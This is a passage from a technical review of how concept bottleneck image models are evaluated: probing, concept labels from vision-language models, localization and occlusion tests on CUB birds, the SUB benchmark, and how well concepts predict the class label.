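When p is trained directly on concept labels, its score measures how well a network can learn the concepts from the data, so a high score is always good. When an analyst extracts p from an existing network f, the score is supposed to measure what f has encoded, so a good extractor should score low on any concept that f has discarded.

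dSprites makes the difference plain. A network that names the shape has no need to keep the position, so an ideal extraction from it would get the shape right every time and the horizontal position right about 1 time in 16, which is chance. CME's scores followed this general pattern. Averaging over all the concepts would count the low scores against CME. It would give the best marks to a separate network that learned every factor from the pixels, although that network's score would carry no information about f. Colour, which never varies, distorts the average in the other direction, since every predictor scores 100% on it.

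Low scores on irrelevant concepts also need careful interpretation. The first layers of an image network usually preserve much of the picture, so a powerful enough predictor could read the position from them even if later layers discard it. CME searches all the layers, which makes this more likely, so its low scores depend partly on how simple its predictors are and how few labels it has. To find out whether position could still influence the label, an analyst would do better to look only at the last layers.

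### What a probe can and cannot show

Koh and colleagues compared the two kinds of p by training linear probes on their standard model.

| Measure | Probe on the standard model | Sequential bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| CUB concept error | 0.093 | 0.034 |
| CUB F1 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| X-ray concept error (root mean square) | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| X-ray correlation with true values | 0.72 | 0.84 |

The x-ray findings had been rescaled to a common spread, so always guessing the mean would give an error of about 1. Judging by the squared errors, the bottleneck accounts for roughly 72% of the variation in the findings and the probe for 54%. On CUB, if the majority-value baseline is near 80%, the probe removes about half of the baseline's errors. The standard models evidently contain a good deal of concept information, but a linear probe can extract less of it than a network can learn by training on the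 concepts.

How much less is uncertain, because the result depends on which layer the probe uses. For the x-rays, Koh and colleagues tried the output of every block of the network and reported the best result. For CUB, they used a single fully connected layer near the output. The CME study's Net2Vec baseline, which is also linear, used the last convolutional block of the same type of network and reached an F1 of 0.859. The two studies trained separate networks, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a better choice of layer might close more than half of the gap between 0.77 and 0.92.

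A probe can score poorly for at least two reasons. The network may not represent the concept, or it may represent it in a form that no linear function can extract. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) treat both as the easier kind of failure because the low accuracy makes them easy to notice. They are more concerned with probes that score well by detecting something correlated with the concept.

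To show how easily this happens, they trained probes only on images without the concept. They used a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and tested 148 object concepts. For "horse", they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then ran it on more images without horses until it had wrongly flagged 50 of them, and trained a second probe to separate those 50 from ordinary horse-free images. On real examples of the concepts, the ordinary probes averaged 81% and the second kind 74%, where guessing would give 50%.

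This is strong evidence that accuracy alone can't show whether a probe detects horses or things that accompany them. It doesn't show how much of the ordinary probe's 81% comes from context, because that probe learned from real horses and its choice of false positives passes on some of what it learned. For example, a cow may be among the false positives because its legs and coat look like a horse's, and those features aren't background.

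The study also shows why probe accuracy has to be measured on held-out images. The activations had far more dimensions than there were training images (100), and the ordinary probes separated those images perfectly for all 148 concepts. High accuracy on held-out images still doesn't show that the probe has found the concept itself, or that f uses it.

### Concepts learned without expert labels

Post-hoc bottlenecks often have no expert labels for the images they are meant to explain. Schmalwasser and colleagues analyse what can go wrong in that case. Let h(x) be the frozen network's activations and π the learned projection from activations to concepts, so that p(x) = π(h(x)). Their definition of faithfulness requires π to minimise

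J_task(π) = E[L(π(h(x)), c)]

where L is the loss, c the true concept values and E the average over the task's images. Even the smallest error that a projection of this kind can reach may still be large. If the activations contain no trace of beak length, the best available projection satisfies the definition and is useless for beak length.

**Training on other images.** Some methods learn π from a separate annotated collection such as Broden, a set of everyday images with labelled objects, parts and textures. Its striped things may look quite unlike striped birds. This is a covariate shift: the meaning of the concept stays the same while the distribution of images changes. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a known bound on the resulting error:

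J_task ≤ J_aux + ½d + Ω + λ

J_aux is the absolute error on the auxiliary images, and d measures how much the two sets of images differ. Ω allows for finite samples, and λ is the lowest combined error that any one projection can reach on both sets. The paper treats λ as negligible on the ground that the concept means the same in both sets. That isn't quite enough, because a single linear projection must also be able to express this meaning for both.

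The bound is attractive because d can be computed without concept labels from the task. The analyst trains a classifier to tell auxiliary activations from task activations, records its error rate ε, and computes d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε). This gives a d of 0 when the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5) and 2 when it separates the two sets perfectly. At d = 2, the term ½d alone equals 1, which is already the largest possible absolute error on values between 0 and 1. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for very different datasets, and d is useful mainly for ranking candidate datasets.

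**Training on substitute labels.** Other methods keep the task's own images and let a vision-language model label them. Write c̃(x) for the supplied labels and c(x) for the true ones. Training makes the gap between π's predictions and c̃ uncorrelated with the activations. What remains of the gradient of the true objective is then proportional to

E[(c̃(x) − c(x)) ⊗ h(x)]

The symbol ⊗ means that every concept's label error is multiplied by every activation. If the averages of these products are all zero, π is as good as if it had learned from true labels. They are zero when the labels are correct, and also when the label errors are unrelated to the activations. A model that predicts a boat whenever it detects water makes harmful errors, because they are related to the activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore measure both the size of the label errors and their absolute correlation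 with each activation, and count a concept as at risk when both are large.

They tested both routes on Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects that each have a shape, a colour and a texture. The task is to sort images of single objects into 36 classes. In the table, the learned classifier is a q trained on π's outputs, and the fixed rule is the correct mapping from true concepts to classes.

| How π learned the concepts | Concept accuracy on its own training source | Concept accuracy on the task | Learned classifier | Fixed rule |
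|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, several objects that all share the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, several objects, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, visually unrelated images | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of labels flipped at random | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% |
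| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The projection learned from unrelated images predicts concepts with 98% accuracy on data like its training data, but with 77% accuracy on the task's data. High concept accuracy on the training source therefore doesn't guarantee high accuracy elsewhere. The learned classifier still performs well despite the concept errors, as it can even with random projections, but the fixed rule's accuracy falls to 21%.

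Majority values also make the task column harder to interpret. Each object has only three of the concepts, so most are absent from any one image. If the 36 classes come from three values for two of the attributes and four for the third, always answering "absent" scores 70%. By comparison, 77% is poor, and Grounding DINO's 85% is much less impressive than it looks. Schmalwasser and colleagues note that this detector had trouble detecting the concepts at all. Applied to its scores, the fixed rule reaches 4% accuracy, barely above the 3% expected from random guessing.

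The second row shows a milder fault. The projection's concept directions are almost the same as those learned from true labels on task images (cosine similarity 0.97), but its yes-or-no answers are no better than the likely baseline. The cutoff is probably in the wrong place, since a single striped object may activate the direction less than a picture full of striped objects. The fixed rule still reaches 99%, presumably because it can compare the scores. Cosine similarity has the opposite weakness in the row with random flips, where it is only 0.02 although concept accuracy is 98%, evidently because very different directions can separate the same images.

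The random-flip result supports the claim that unsystematic errors do little harm, but the explanation needs correcting. Flipping a label can only change "absent" to "present" or the reverse, so the errors are negatively correlated with the concept and with any activation that tracks it. They therefore don't strictly meet the condition of zero correlation, although Schmalwasser and colleagues found the measured correlations to be negligible. Random flips do preserve the cutoff. With a quarter of the labels flipped, images with the concept are labeled "present" three times in four and images without it one time in four, so a threshold of one half still separates the two groups.

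The two proposed measures had mixed results. Estimated divergence had a correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy of above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 on CUB and Broden. However, the CUB test involved only two datasets and required rough matches such as "upperparts" with "body", which weaken the assumption that the concept's meaning stays the same. The correlation measure distinguished the labels of all three vision-language models from random noise, on Elements and on 50 CUB concepts, but it ranked the models poorly. It favoured Grounding DINO, which had the lowest average correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3) but by far the worst result under the fixed rule. Such small differences in average correlation are a weak basis for choosing a labeller.

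### How good are labels from vision-language models?

Researchers can also check label quality directly wherever human annotations exist. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared three models' labels with human annotations on CUB, CelebA and Shapes3d, a synthetic dataset of coloured objects in a room. They gave each model the list of concepts that the human annotators had used. Precision is the share of a model's "present" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of concepts actually present that the model labels "present". The figures average each measure over classes and concepts.

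| Labelling model | CUB precision / recall | CelebA precision / recall | Shapes3d precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

No model is reliable across all three datasets. The labels are worst for Shapes3d, even though its concepts are as simple as "red wall" or "cube shaped object". Debole and colleagues suspect that the synthetic images are too unlike the models' training data, which would also explain why Grounding DINO does poorly on Elements. All three models are fairly small or old by current standards, and the researchers left larger ones for later work. The figures are for the labellers that these bottlenecks have typically used, and a newer model might do much better.

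Another problem with LLaVA's high precision on CUB is that the prompt included the class of each image along with the question of whether a concept was present. Since CUB's reference labels are class-level, a model trained on descriptions of a cardinal's typical plumage could answer correctly without using the photograph. The score may therefore measure knowledge of birds as much as the ability to see a concept in an image.

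Debole and colleagues then trained bottlenecks on such labels and scored their concepts by AUC. They chose AUC because accuracy is misleading for rare concepts and because some of the methods output similarity scores rather than yes-or-no values. On CUB, the AUC was 0.91 for a bottleneck trained on human labels, 0.79 for one trained on Grounding DINO's labels, and 0.25 for one trained on CLIP similarities. The Grounding DINO result is consistent with the detector's good labels on CUB.

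That last figure is hard to interpret. Uninformative scores should give an AUC of about 0.5, and 0.25 means that images without the concept usually score higher than images with it. Reversing every score would raise the AUC to 0.75. Many of the study's other values are also below 0.5, including those for all three vision-language bottlenecks on CelebA (0.32 to 0.41). The paper gives no reason beyond poor annotations, but noisy labels would normally pull an AUC towards 0.5 rather than far below it, so an inverted scale or some other systematic effect may be involved. The values show that these concept scores don't match the human labels, but a bottleneck at 0.25 isn't necessarily less informative about the concepts than one at 0.43.

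## Testing whether a concept score depends on the right visual evidence

A concept predictor can give the right value for "grey wing" without using the wing. If every image of one gull species has that label and the head is enough to identify the species, a predictor that uses only the head will be as accurate as one that uses the wing.

In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) removed the bird's head from a photograph and found that a standard bottleneck model's probability for "grey forehead" fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%. One image is weak evidence, but researchers have since run tests of this kind on thousands of images. Localization tests check whether a concept's score peaks near the body part the concept names. Occlusion tests hide that part and measure how far the score falls.

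### Localization: where the score peaks

A localization test needs a map of how much each region of the image contributes to the concept score. An ordinary bottleneck has no such map, because it averages its features over the whole image before predicting the concepts. Huang and colleagues estimated one with Grad-CAM++, which uses gradients to find influential regions. They cropped each photograph to the bird, centred a box of 90 by 90 pixels on the map's peak, and checked whether the annotated body part lay inside. A concept's localization score is the share of images showing that concept in which the part lay inside the box, and the model's score is the average over concepts.

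Standard bottlenecks built on eight networks scored between 11.7% and 26.2%. The one with the highest species accuracy (81.5%) had the lowest localization score. If the images were 224 pixels wide, the usual size for these networks, the box covers about 16% of the image, so a box placed at random would score about as well as the three vision transformers in the study (11.7% to 13.7%).

These low scores may be partly due to the maps, since Grad-CAM++ only approximates what a network uses. Huang and colleagues also proposed a bottleneck that predicts concepts from particular image regions, and it scored between 42.4% and 70.5%. But they located its peaks with the model's own maps rather than Grad-CAM++, so the difference in scores could come from the measuring method as well as the model.

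Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, ran a similar test on post-hoc bottlenecks. To compute their concept location metric, they take the concepts that contribute most to a prediction, mark the most active part of each concept's map, and check whether the centre of the right body part falls inside. The top concept passed 13.3% of the time when they marked one-twelfth of the image, compared with about 8% for a random region, and 59.0% of the time when they marked half the image.

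Saralajew and colleagues audited CUB models without using approximate maps. Each concept score in their locally constrained model is the best match found in any 33-by-33-pixel patch, so the patch that produced the score is known exactly. In images 224 pixels wide, they counted a concept as correctly located if the centre of that patch lay within about 34 pixels of the annotated body part. A random point would pass about 7% of the time.

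The test included only cases in which the body part was visible, the model predicted the concept, and the annotator was fairly sure the concept was present. This left about 68,000 image–concept pairs for the model trained on class-level labels and 77,000 for the one trained on instance-level labels. Neither model was trained on the part positions.

| Body region | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on instance-level labels |
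|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All pairs | 0.42 | 0.48 |

With class-level labels, the model locates wing concepts on the wing only about a fifth of the time. Saralajew and colleagues found that it mostly predicts body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which identifies the species well. The 0.80 for head concepts is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model whose scores always peaked on the head would locate every head concept correctly, whatever the concept meant.

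Instance-level labels weaken this shortcut because they vary between images of the same species. The overall score rises by only 0.06 because a loss on the head partly offsets the gains on the body and wing, so an average over all concepts would hide most of the change. Tails and legs score close to a random point under both kinds of label. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this to the parts' small size, their position at the edge of the bird and the coarse grid of patches.

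They also compared concepts that share a description but name different parts, such as a white throat and a white belly. The peak for each concept should lie closer to its own part than to the other. This held in 51.9% of cases with class-level training and 56.9% with instance-level training, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the better model barely distinguishes parts that share a colour or pattern.

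### Occlusion: what happens when the part is hidden

A peak shows where the evidence for a concept is strongest, but the score might hardly change without that evidence. Occlusion measures that change, and it works on any model because it needs no map. The tester records the concept score, hides the named part, runs the model again and records the drop. Hiding anything makes an image look unnatural, which can lower scores by itself, so the tester repeats the procedure with a mask in a random place and another over an unrelated part. The drop should be clearly larger when the named part is hidden than with either of these masks.

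Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, put this idea into a formal definition. A concept's local region is the smallest set of input features that fully determines its value, and a model respects locality if changes outside that region leave the concept's score alone. For an image x, their measure of relevant masking is

(1/k) Σⱼ |pⱼ(x with region j masked) − pⱼ(x)|

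where pⱼ is the predicted value of concept j. Irrelevant masking is the same average when the mask covers the regions of other concepts that do not overlap with region j. A sound predictor should have a high value on the first measure and a low value on the second. According to Saralajew and colleagues, the CUB experiments of Raman and colleagues changed concept accuracy by at most 3.5 points, whichever region they masked.

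Raman and colleagues also searched for the largest change they could cause in a concept's score by altering only the features outside its region. Many models failed this stricter test, even on data in which nothing outside the region predicted the concept. But small, carefully chosen changes can mislead most neural networks, so a model can fail this test without relying on outside evidence in ordinary images.

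Saralajew and colleagues blurred body parts in the images given to their locally constrained model and to a concept embedding model, both trained on class-level labels. They reported the drop from blurring the named part and how much larger it was than the drop under each control mask. The control drops below are the first figure minus the second.

| Measure | Locally constrained model | Concept embedding model |
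|---|---|---|
| Range of possible scores | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Image–concept pairs | 69,228 | 25,994 |
| Drop, named part blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Drop, random mask | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| Drop, unrelated part blurred | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| Species prediction changes (named part blurred) | 29.1% | 19.4% |

The two drops are on different scales, so their ratio doesn't show that the locally constrained model is thirteen times as sensitive to the right evidence. One model outputs cosine similarities and the other outputs probabilities. Halving 0.437 to allow for the wider range of cosine similarities wouldn't make the drops comparable, because a probability near 0 or 1 changes little even when the model's raw score changes a lot. If the raw score for a concept falls from 6 to 3, for example, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.953. The models also use different networks, crop the photographs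 differently and were tested on different pairs.

Comparisons within each column are more reliable because the scale and the model stay the same. For the locally constrained model, blurring the named part lowers the score about five times as much as a random mask does. For the concept embedding model, it lowers the score only twice as much as a random mask does, and hardly more than blurring an unrelated part. Yet this model's species prediction still changes in 19.4% of cases. Someone reading only its concept scores would see almost no difference between the two images and couldn't tell why the prediction changed.

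The locally constrained model's result is also less reassuring than it looks on average. Blurring an unrelated part lowers its scores about two-thirds as much as blurring the right one. Saralajew and colleagues found a drop of 0.755 when the blurred part belonged to the head, but only 0.135 for other parts. This agrees with the localization results, since a model that predicts wing colour from the head should have only a small drop in its score when the wing is blurred.

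The concept score can also drop only slightly when a model uses the right evidence, because the mask may hide one wing and leave the other visible. Occlusion can't show whether the score would change if the same wing were a different colour.

### SUB: changing the part instead of hiding it

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model detects an attribute in the image or infers it from the bird's species. Each synthetic image shows a known species with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A model that infers the crown's colour from the species will report blue.

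When prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown, image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two images in parallel from the same random noise, one of the yellow-crowned blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step they averaged the two images' updates wherever these were similar, and they reduced this averaging as the images took shape. They then discarded the second image.

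They chose 33 species that a bird classifier recognised in every unmodified test image from the generator. For each pairing of species and attribute, they generated 500 images, and a vision-language model selected the 50 that showed the new attribute most clearly. People then checked samples and removed unreliable attributes and pairings. The final set has 38,400 images covering 32 attributes and 768 pairings. For the 17 attributes that are also among the usual 112 CUB concepts, human checkers judged 98.9% of the labels correct.

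Bader and colleagues evaluated the bottlenecks on those 17 attributes. The table's third column is 100% minus their score for correctly leaving out the removed attribute.

| Model | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the removed attribute | Concept accuracy on ordinary CUB images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck, class-level labels | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
| Joint bottleneck, class-level labels | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
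| Independent bottleneck, instance-level labels | 32.8% | 26.4% | 85.3% |
| Joint bottleneck, instance-level labels | 27.1% | 32.9% | 86.0% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| Separate model for each concept | 0.4% | 0.0% | 79.4% |
| Human volunteers | 94.0% | 3.2% | 82.5% |

The two bottlenecks trained on class-level labels predict about 97% of concept values correctly on ordinary photographs. On SUB, however, they predict the removed attribute more often than the one that replaced it, which is strong evidence that they infer attributes from the species. Instance-level training makes them predict the removed attribute less often but doesn't make them better at detecting the new one.

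Bader and colleagues describe every model as below chance because a coin toss would detect the new attribute half the time. This is too harsh for the concept embedding model, which wrongly predicts the removed attribute in only 12.8% of images, while a coin toss would do so in half. However, this version of the model may not be typical, because its 81.3% accuracy on ordinary images is far below the roughly 95% that Saralajew and colleagues measured for the same design. The separate models for each concept seem to have learned to predict "absent" almost every time, which would also explain why their accuracy on ordinary images is close to the majority-value baseline of about 80%.

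Part of the poor performance could come from using generated images rather than photographs. Testing the same models on unmodified synthetic birds would show how much. But unfamiliar image quality doesn't easily explain why a model keeps predicting the blue crown that a blue jay normally has.

Vision-language models have a milder form of the problem. Bader and colleagues had six models choose one option from each group of attributes, such as the possible crown colours. The best model chose the new attribute in 46.8% of images, compared with 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people. The models chose the removed attribute in 18% to 27% of images, two to three times as often as by chance.

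### Scoring the explanation that a user sees

A user normally sees only the few concepts that contributed most to a prediction. The concept existence metric of Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett checks whether those concepts are in the image. It multiplies each concept's score by its weight for the predicted class, ranks the concepts by the product, and reports the share of the top-ranked concepts that the annotations mark as present.

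For post-hoc bottlenecks on CUB, the top concept was present in 49.3% of test images, and in 55.4% of those the model classified correctly. A concept chosen at random would be present about a fifth of the time. In one explanation for an American redstart, a bird with a black throat, the most important concept was "white throat".

The metric can count sound reasoning as an error, though. A negative score multiplied by a negative weight gives a positive contribution, so "white throat" may rank first because its absence supports the prediction. Even then, an explanation that shows only the concept's name would mislead the reader. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett call their metrics sanity checks and don't claim that these measure how useful an explanation is. They tested the metrics on one kind of model and one dataset.

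Neither metric works for concepts that an algorithm discovers, because these have no agreed name or body part. *FaCT* gives examples of discovered concepts that part annotations miss, such as a ship's mast, or that are narrower than any annotated part, such as the white stripe on a dog's face. Its C²-score measures instead whether a concept picks out similar things in different images. A separate vision model, DINOv2, first describes every pixel by a list of numbers. For each image I, the method averages these descriptions, giving more weight to pixels that contribute more to the concept, and obtains a summary E(I). It then compares the summaries for all pairs of images:

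consistency = Σ S(I) S(J) cos(E(I), E(J)), summed over pairs with I ≠ J

S(I) is the concept's activation on image I, scaled so that the activations sum to 1. The C²-score is the average consistency of all concepts minus the consistency of a "concept" that highlights random pixels. *FaCT*'s concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the individual channels of a comparable network. In a user study, 38 volunteers also rated *FaCT*'s concepts as easier to interpret than such channels, and the paper reports that the C²-score correlates with people's ratings.

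A consistent concept can still have the wrong name. If a score labelled "grey wing" always responded to gulls' heads, it would pick out similar things in every image and could receive a high C²-score. The measure therefore suits concepts that a person names only after seeing what they highlight.

*CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) measures which explanations people prefer, using five multimodal language models as raters. Each model receives an image, its true class, the bottleneck's prediction and the top five concepts with their weights, then rates the explanation from 1 to 9. The benchmark adds the ratings and rescales the total to between 0 and 1. Researchers can use this score to compare bottlenecks that use entirely different concepts.

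To check the ratings, Karadag and colleagues collected 2,700 human judgements on 900 pairs of explanations. Where people had a clear preference, the five models' combined ratings matched it 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random rankings. Agreement rose to 83.3% where the three human judges had been unanimous. All three judges gave the same answer for only 31.4% of pairs. The 70.7% figure is probably slightly too high, because Karadag and colleagues used the same human judgements to choose the rating scale and the way of combining the models.

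The benchmark's rankings differ from rankings by accuracy. On ImageNet-100, a set of everyday images in 100 classes, the most accurate of five bottlenecks (84.1%) received the lowest explanation score, 0.37. The top score, 0.74, went to a model with 75.1% accuracy that derives its concepts from image captions. The human study included neither model, so the evidence that the ratings match human preferences is less direct for them.

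CBX-Bench also doesn't test what the bottleneck computes. A bottleneck that only looked up the typical attributes of a species could still receive high ratings, because those concepts would usually fit both the picture and the label. Karadag and colleagues therefore present the scores as relative preferences, not as proof of faithfulness.

### Is correlated evidence legitimate evidence?

One could object that these tests hold models to a standard that people don't meet. A birdwatcher who sees a cardinal's head above a fence can usually infer correctly that the hidden tail is red. A model that ignored such correlations between attributes would make more mistakes. Class-level labels even require this kind of inference.

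This defends the score well as an estimate of the bird's attributes, but less well as an explanation. If the model recognises the cardinal from its head, infers a red tail from the species, and then gives the red tail as a reason for answering "cardinal", the reasoning is circular. Raman and colleagues make the related argument that such predictions blur the separation between concepts and labels on which the explanation depends, and make the concepts less robust to changes elsewhere in the image. In practice, as SUB shows, the inference fails on unusual birds, where a user would most need an accurate description.

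Saralajew and colleagues add an argument about correcting concept scores. Suppose a user sees that a bird's beak isn't curved and lowers the score for "curved beak". The user means to correct only the information about the beak. But if the score has followed cues to the species during training, the label predictor has learned to treat it as evidence about the species as a whole, so it will respond to the correction as if much more than the beak had changed.

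The reply is convincing when a user can see the named part and is expected to check it. For hidden parts, the objection is still partly convincing, but a user would need to know that the model inferred the value rather than observed it. Saralajew and colleagues didn't correct any scores in their audit, so the harm to corrections is a prediction from their results rather than a measurement.

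## Measuring how well concepts predict the label

Even if p predicted the concepts for every visible body part correctly, q could identify the species only if those concepts distinguish the 200 species. To test the concepts separately, an analyst trains q on annotated concept values and measures its task accuracy on the annotations of held-out images. Errors in p can't lower this accuracy, because the test doesn't use p.

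The aim is to estimate the accuracy of the best possible q. For each list of concept values c, the best q answers with the species that has that list most often, so its accuracy is

A = Σ max_y P(c, y)

The sum runs over all possible lists, and P(c, y) is the share of images with list c and species y. With 112 yes-or-no concepts, there are about 5 × 10³³ possible lists, too many to count how often each occurs, so analysts train an ordinary classifier as q and use its accuracy as the estimate. This estimate will usually be somewhat low because the classifier may not find the best rule.

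### Annotated against predicted concepts

An analyst can choose separately what q learns from and what it receives in the test.

| Training input of q | Test input of q | Task accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated concepts | Annotated concepts | 96.4% |
| Annotated concepts | Predicted concepts | 76.0% |
| Predicted concepts | Predicted concepts | 75.7% |

The first row is the logistic regression of Kazhdan and colleagues, and the other two are the independent and sequential bottlenecks of Koh and colleagues. The two bottlenecks differ by less than the variation between runs, so training q on p's predictions makes almost no difference here. The loss of about 20 points when q receives predicted values measures the effect of p's errors only if the annotations describe what each photograph shows, which class-level labels often fail to do.

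### Class-level labels as a lookup table

Each species has its own fixed list of class-level labels, so every list in the test set also occurs in the training set, and held-out images are no harder for q. It classifies either all photographs of a species correctly or none of them, so an accuracy of 96.4% means that q mislabelled every photograph of about seven species. For the knee x-rays, q can't simply look up a list seen in training, because two images with the same severity grade can have different findings.

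A linear q can avoid even those errors. Let v be the list of species y, with 1 for each concept that is present and 0 for each that is absent, and let the score of y be

score_y(c) = Σ (2vⱼ − 1)cⱼ − Σ vⱼ

This equals minus the number of places where c and v differ, so the species with the matching list always gets the highest score. The missing 3.6 points must come from how the regression was fitted, since the concepts allow 100%. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that the error on CUB did fall to zero when every predicted concept was replaced with its annotated value. The same replacement left an error of about 29% on SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images annotated by domain experts.

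The lookup does not depend on what the concepts mean. Suppose someone replaced the bird attributes with 32 "concepts" whose values were set by coin toss for each species. The chance that at least two of the 200 species would have the same list is about 1 in 200,000, so q could almost certainly reach 100%. In principle eight concepts are enough, because they allow 256 different lists. The finding by Kazhdan and colleagues that 32 concepts are enough for 96% is therefore poor evidence that those 32 matter most for recognising birds.

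A small example shows how much the labels alone can change the result. Suppose there are ten photographs each of a woodpecker, a finch and a sparrow, and one annotator per photograph records whether the bird has a red head and whether it has a long beak.

| Recorded list (red head, long beak) | Woodpeckers | Finches | Sparrows | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 6 | 2 | 0 | Woodpecker |
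| (1, 0) | 1 | 6 | 2 | Finch |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | Woodpecker |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 7 | Sparrow |

The best q gets 6 + 6 + 2 + 7 = 21 of the 30 photographs right, or 70%. Replacing each photograph's concept labels with the majority vote for its species gives every woodpecker (1, 1), every finch (1, 0) and every sparrow (0, 0). The best q then reaches 100%, even though nobody has looked at the photographs again. The original and majority-vote labels agree on 48 of the 60 values, or 80%, so fairly high agreement is compatible with a large difference in task accuracy.

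A q trained on predicted concepts may also do little more than look up the species whose concept list matches best. Saralajew and colleagues converted the predicted scores of a concept embedding model to yes-or-no values and chose the species whose class-level list differed from these values in the fewest places. This rule needs no training and was right for 70.5% of test images, compared with 69.5% for a linear classifier trained on such values.

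### The same test with instance-level labels

Saralajew and colleagues repeated the test with the original annotations of each photograph, keeping the same 112 concepts and 200 species. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network with two layers of 256 units, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The neural network was the most accurate, at 37.5%. Guessing would give 0.5%, so the annotations contain much information about the species, but most of the earlier 96.4% accuracy depends on the majority vote.

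The two kinds of label disagree on about 18% of image–concept pairs, which Saralajew and colleagues trace to hidden parts, majority voting and annotator error. Agreement is lowest for attributes that annotators most often could not see, such as fine details of the wing and tail. Some annotators also marked body and tail attributes when only the head was visible. *A Closer Look* uses the black tern to show what majority voting removes. Most photographs of the species show black underparts, but some show white, and for those a model may have to predict black underparts to identify the species correctly.

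Hidden parts are probably not the largest cause. In about 64% of the disagreements, the annotator marked a concept as present but the class-level list has it as absent. A hidden part would normally produce the reverse. Majority voting can easily cause this more common kind of disagreement. If 40% of annotators call a species' belly rufous, 35% red and 25% buff, no colour has a majority, so the class-level list records no belly colour and contradicts all of those annotations.

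### Why 37.5% is a reference band

Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as the middle of a range rather than an upper limit. Annotation errors lower the figure, so labelling the same attributes more carefully might raise it. The labels are also yes-or-no values, while an image model can detect that a beak is slightly curved or a belly is more rufous than red.

When the researchers kept only the values that annotators had marked as definite, about 55% of the total, accuracy fell well below 37.5%, presumably because the lost information mattered more than the gain in reliability. All three classifiers also learned from only about 24 images per species, which is few for 112 noisy inputs. Because the classifiers performed similarly, a poor choice of q is unlikely to explain the low accuracy, but a larger training set might still improve all three.

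With a bottleneck trained on the same instance-level labels, a linear q does better than 37.5%, reaching 57.2% on the predicted scores and 52.1% on the yes-or-no predictions. Annotated concepts beat predicted ones by about 20 points with class-level labels, but here the predicted scores beat the annotated concepts by about as much. In this case, the difference can't be explained as accuracy lost to p's errors.

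There is an innocent explanation for part of it. Because p learns from many annotators, its score for "rufous belly" can approximate the share of them who would choose that word, which is better evidence than one person's choice. But p may also have learned cues to the species that are unrelated to the belly. We can't tell these explanations apart from the two accuracies alone.

The reference figure also weakens Kazhdan and colleagues' inference that the missing concept information can't be learned from the data. They took 96% as the accuracy the concepts support, but the concepts annotators recorded from each photograph support around 37.5%, and the bottleneck already scores twice that. Their correction experiment doesn't show what p was missing either, because q could look up the species from the 32 corrected values even if p had learned nothing.

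### Choosing q

A linear q gives each concept a weight for each species, so a reader can see how much "red head" added to a score. A decision tree applies a series of tests and can make a red head count only when the beak is long. A neural network can represent almost any rule but is hard to interpret.

With class-level labels, a linear q is enough, as the matching rule shows. With instance-level labels, the form of q could matter. Suppose the males of a species have red heads and dark wings, and the females have brown heads and pale wings. A linear q can't accept both combinations while rejecting a red head with pale wings and a brown head with dark ones. In the audit, however, the network and the trees improved on logistic regression only marginally. On the x-rays, Koh and colleagues replaced a three-layer q with a linear one and found similar task accuracy, although correcting concepts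 helped less with the linear q.

A linear q causes a different problem when p is also linear. Many recent bottlenecks compute concept scores as W_c z, where z holds the features from a frozen network, and then compute class scores as W_F W_c z. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two matrices multiply into one, so the model can behave like a linear classifier on z. On ImageNet-100, such models exceeded 85% accuracy with either random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as concepts.

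Tapli and colleagues then added a non-linear layer to p. Irrelevant concepts now lowered accuracy by about 25 points, so the choice of concepts mattered again. But the model with irrelevant concepts was still right about 60% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

### The number of effective concepts

The collapse into one matrix is complete only if there are enough concepts. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out how many. Suppose z has d features and p computes k concept scores with random weights. For any linear classifier w·z + b, the best linear q on the random scores has an expected squared error of at most

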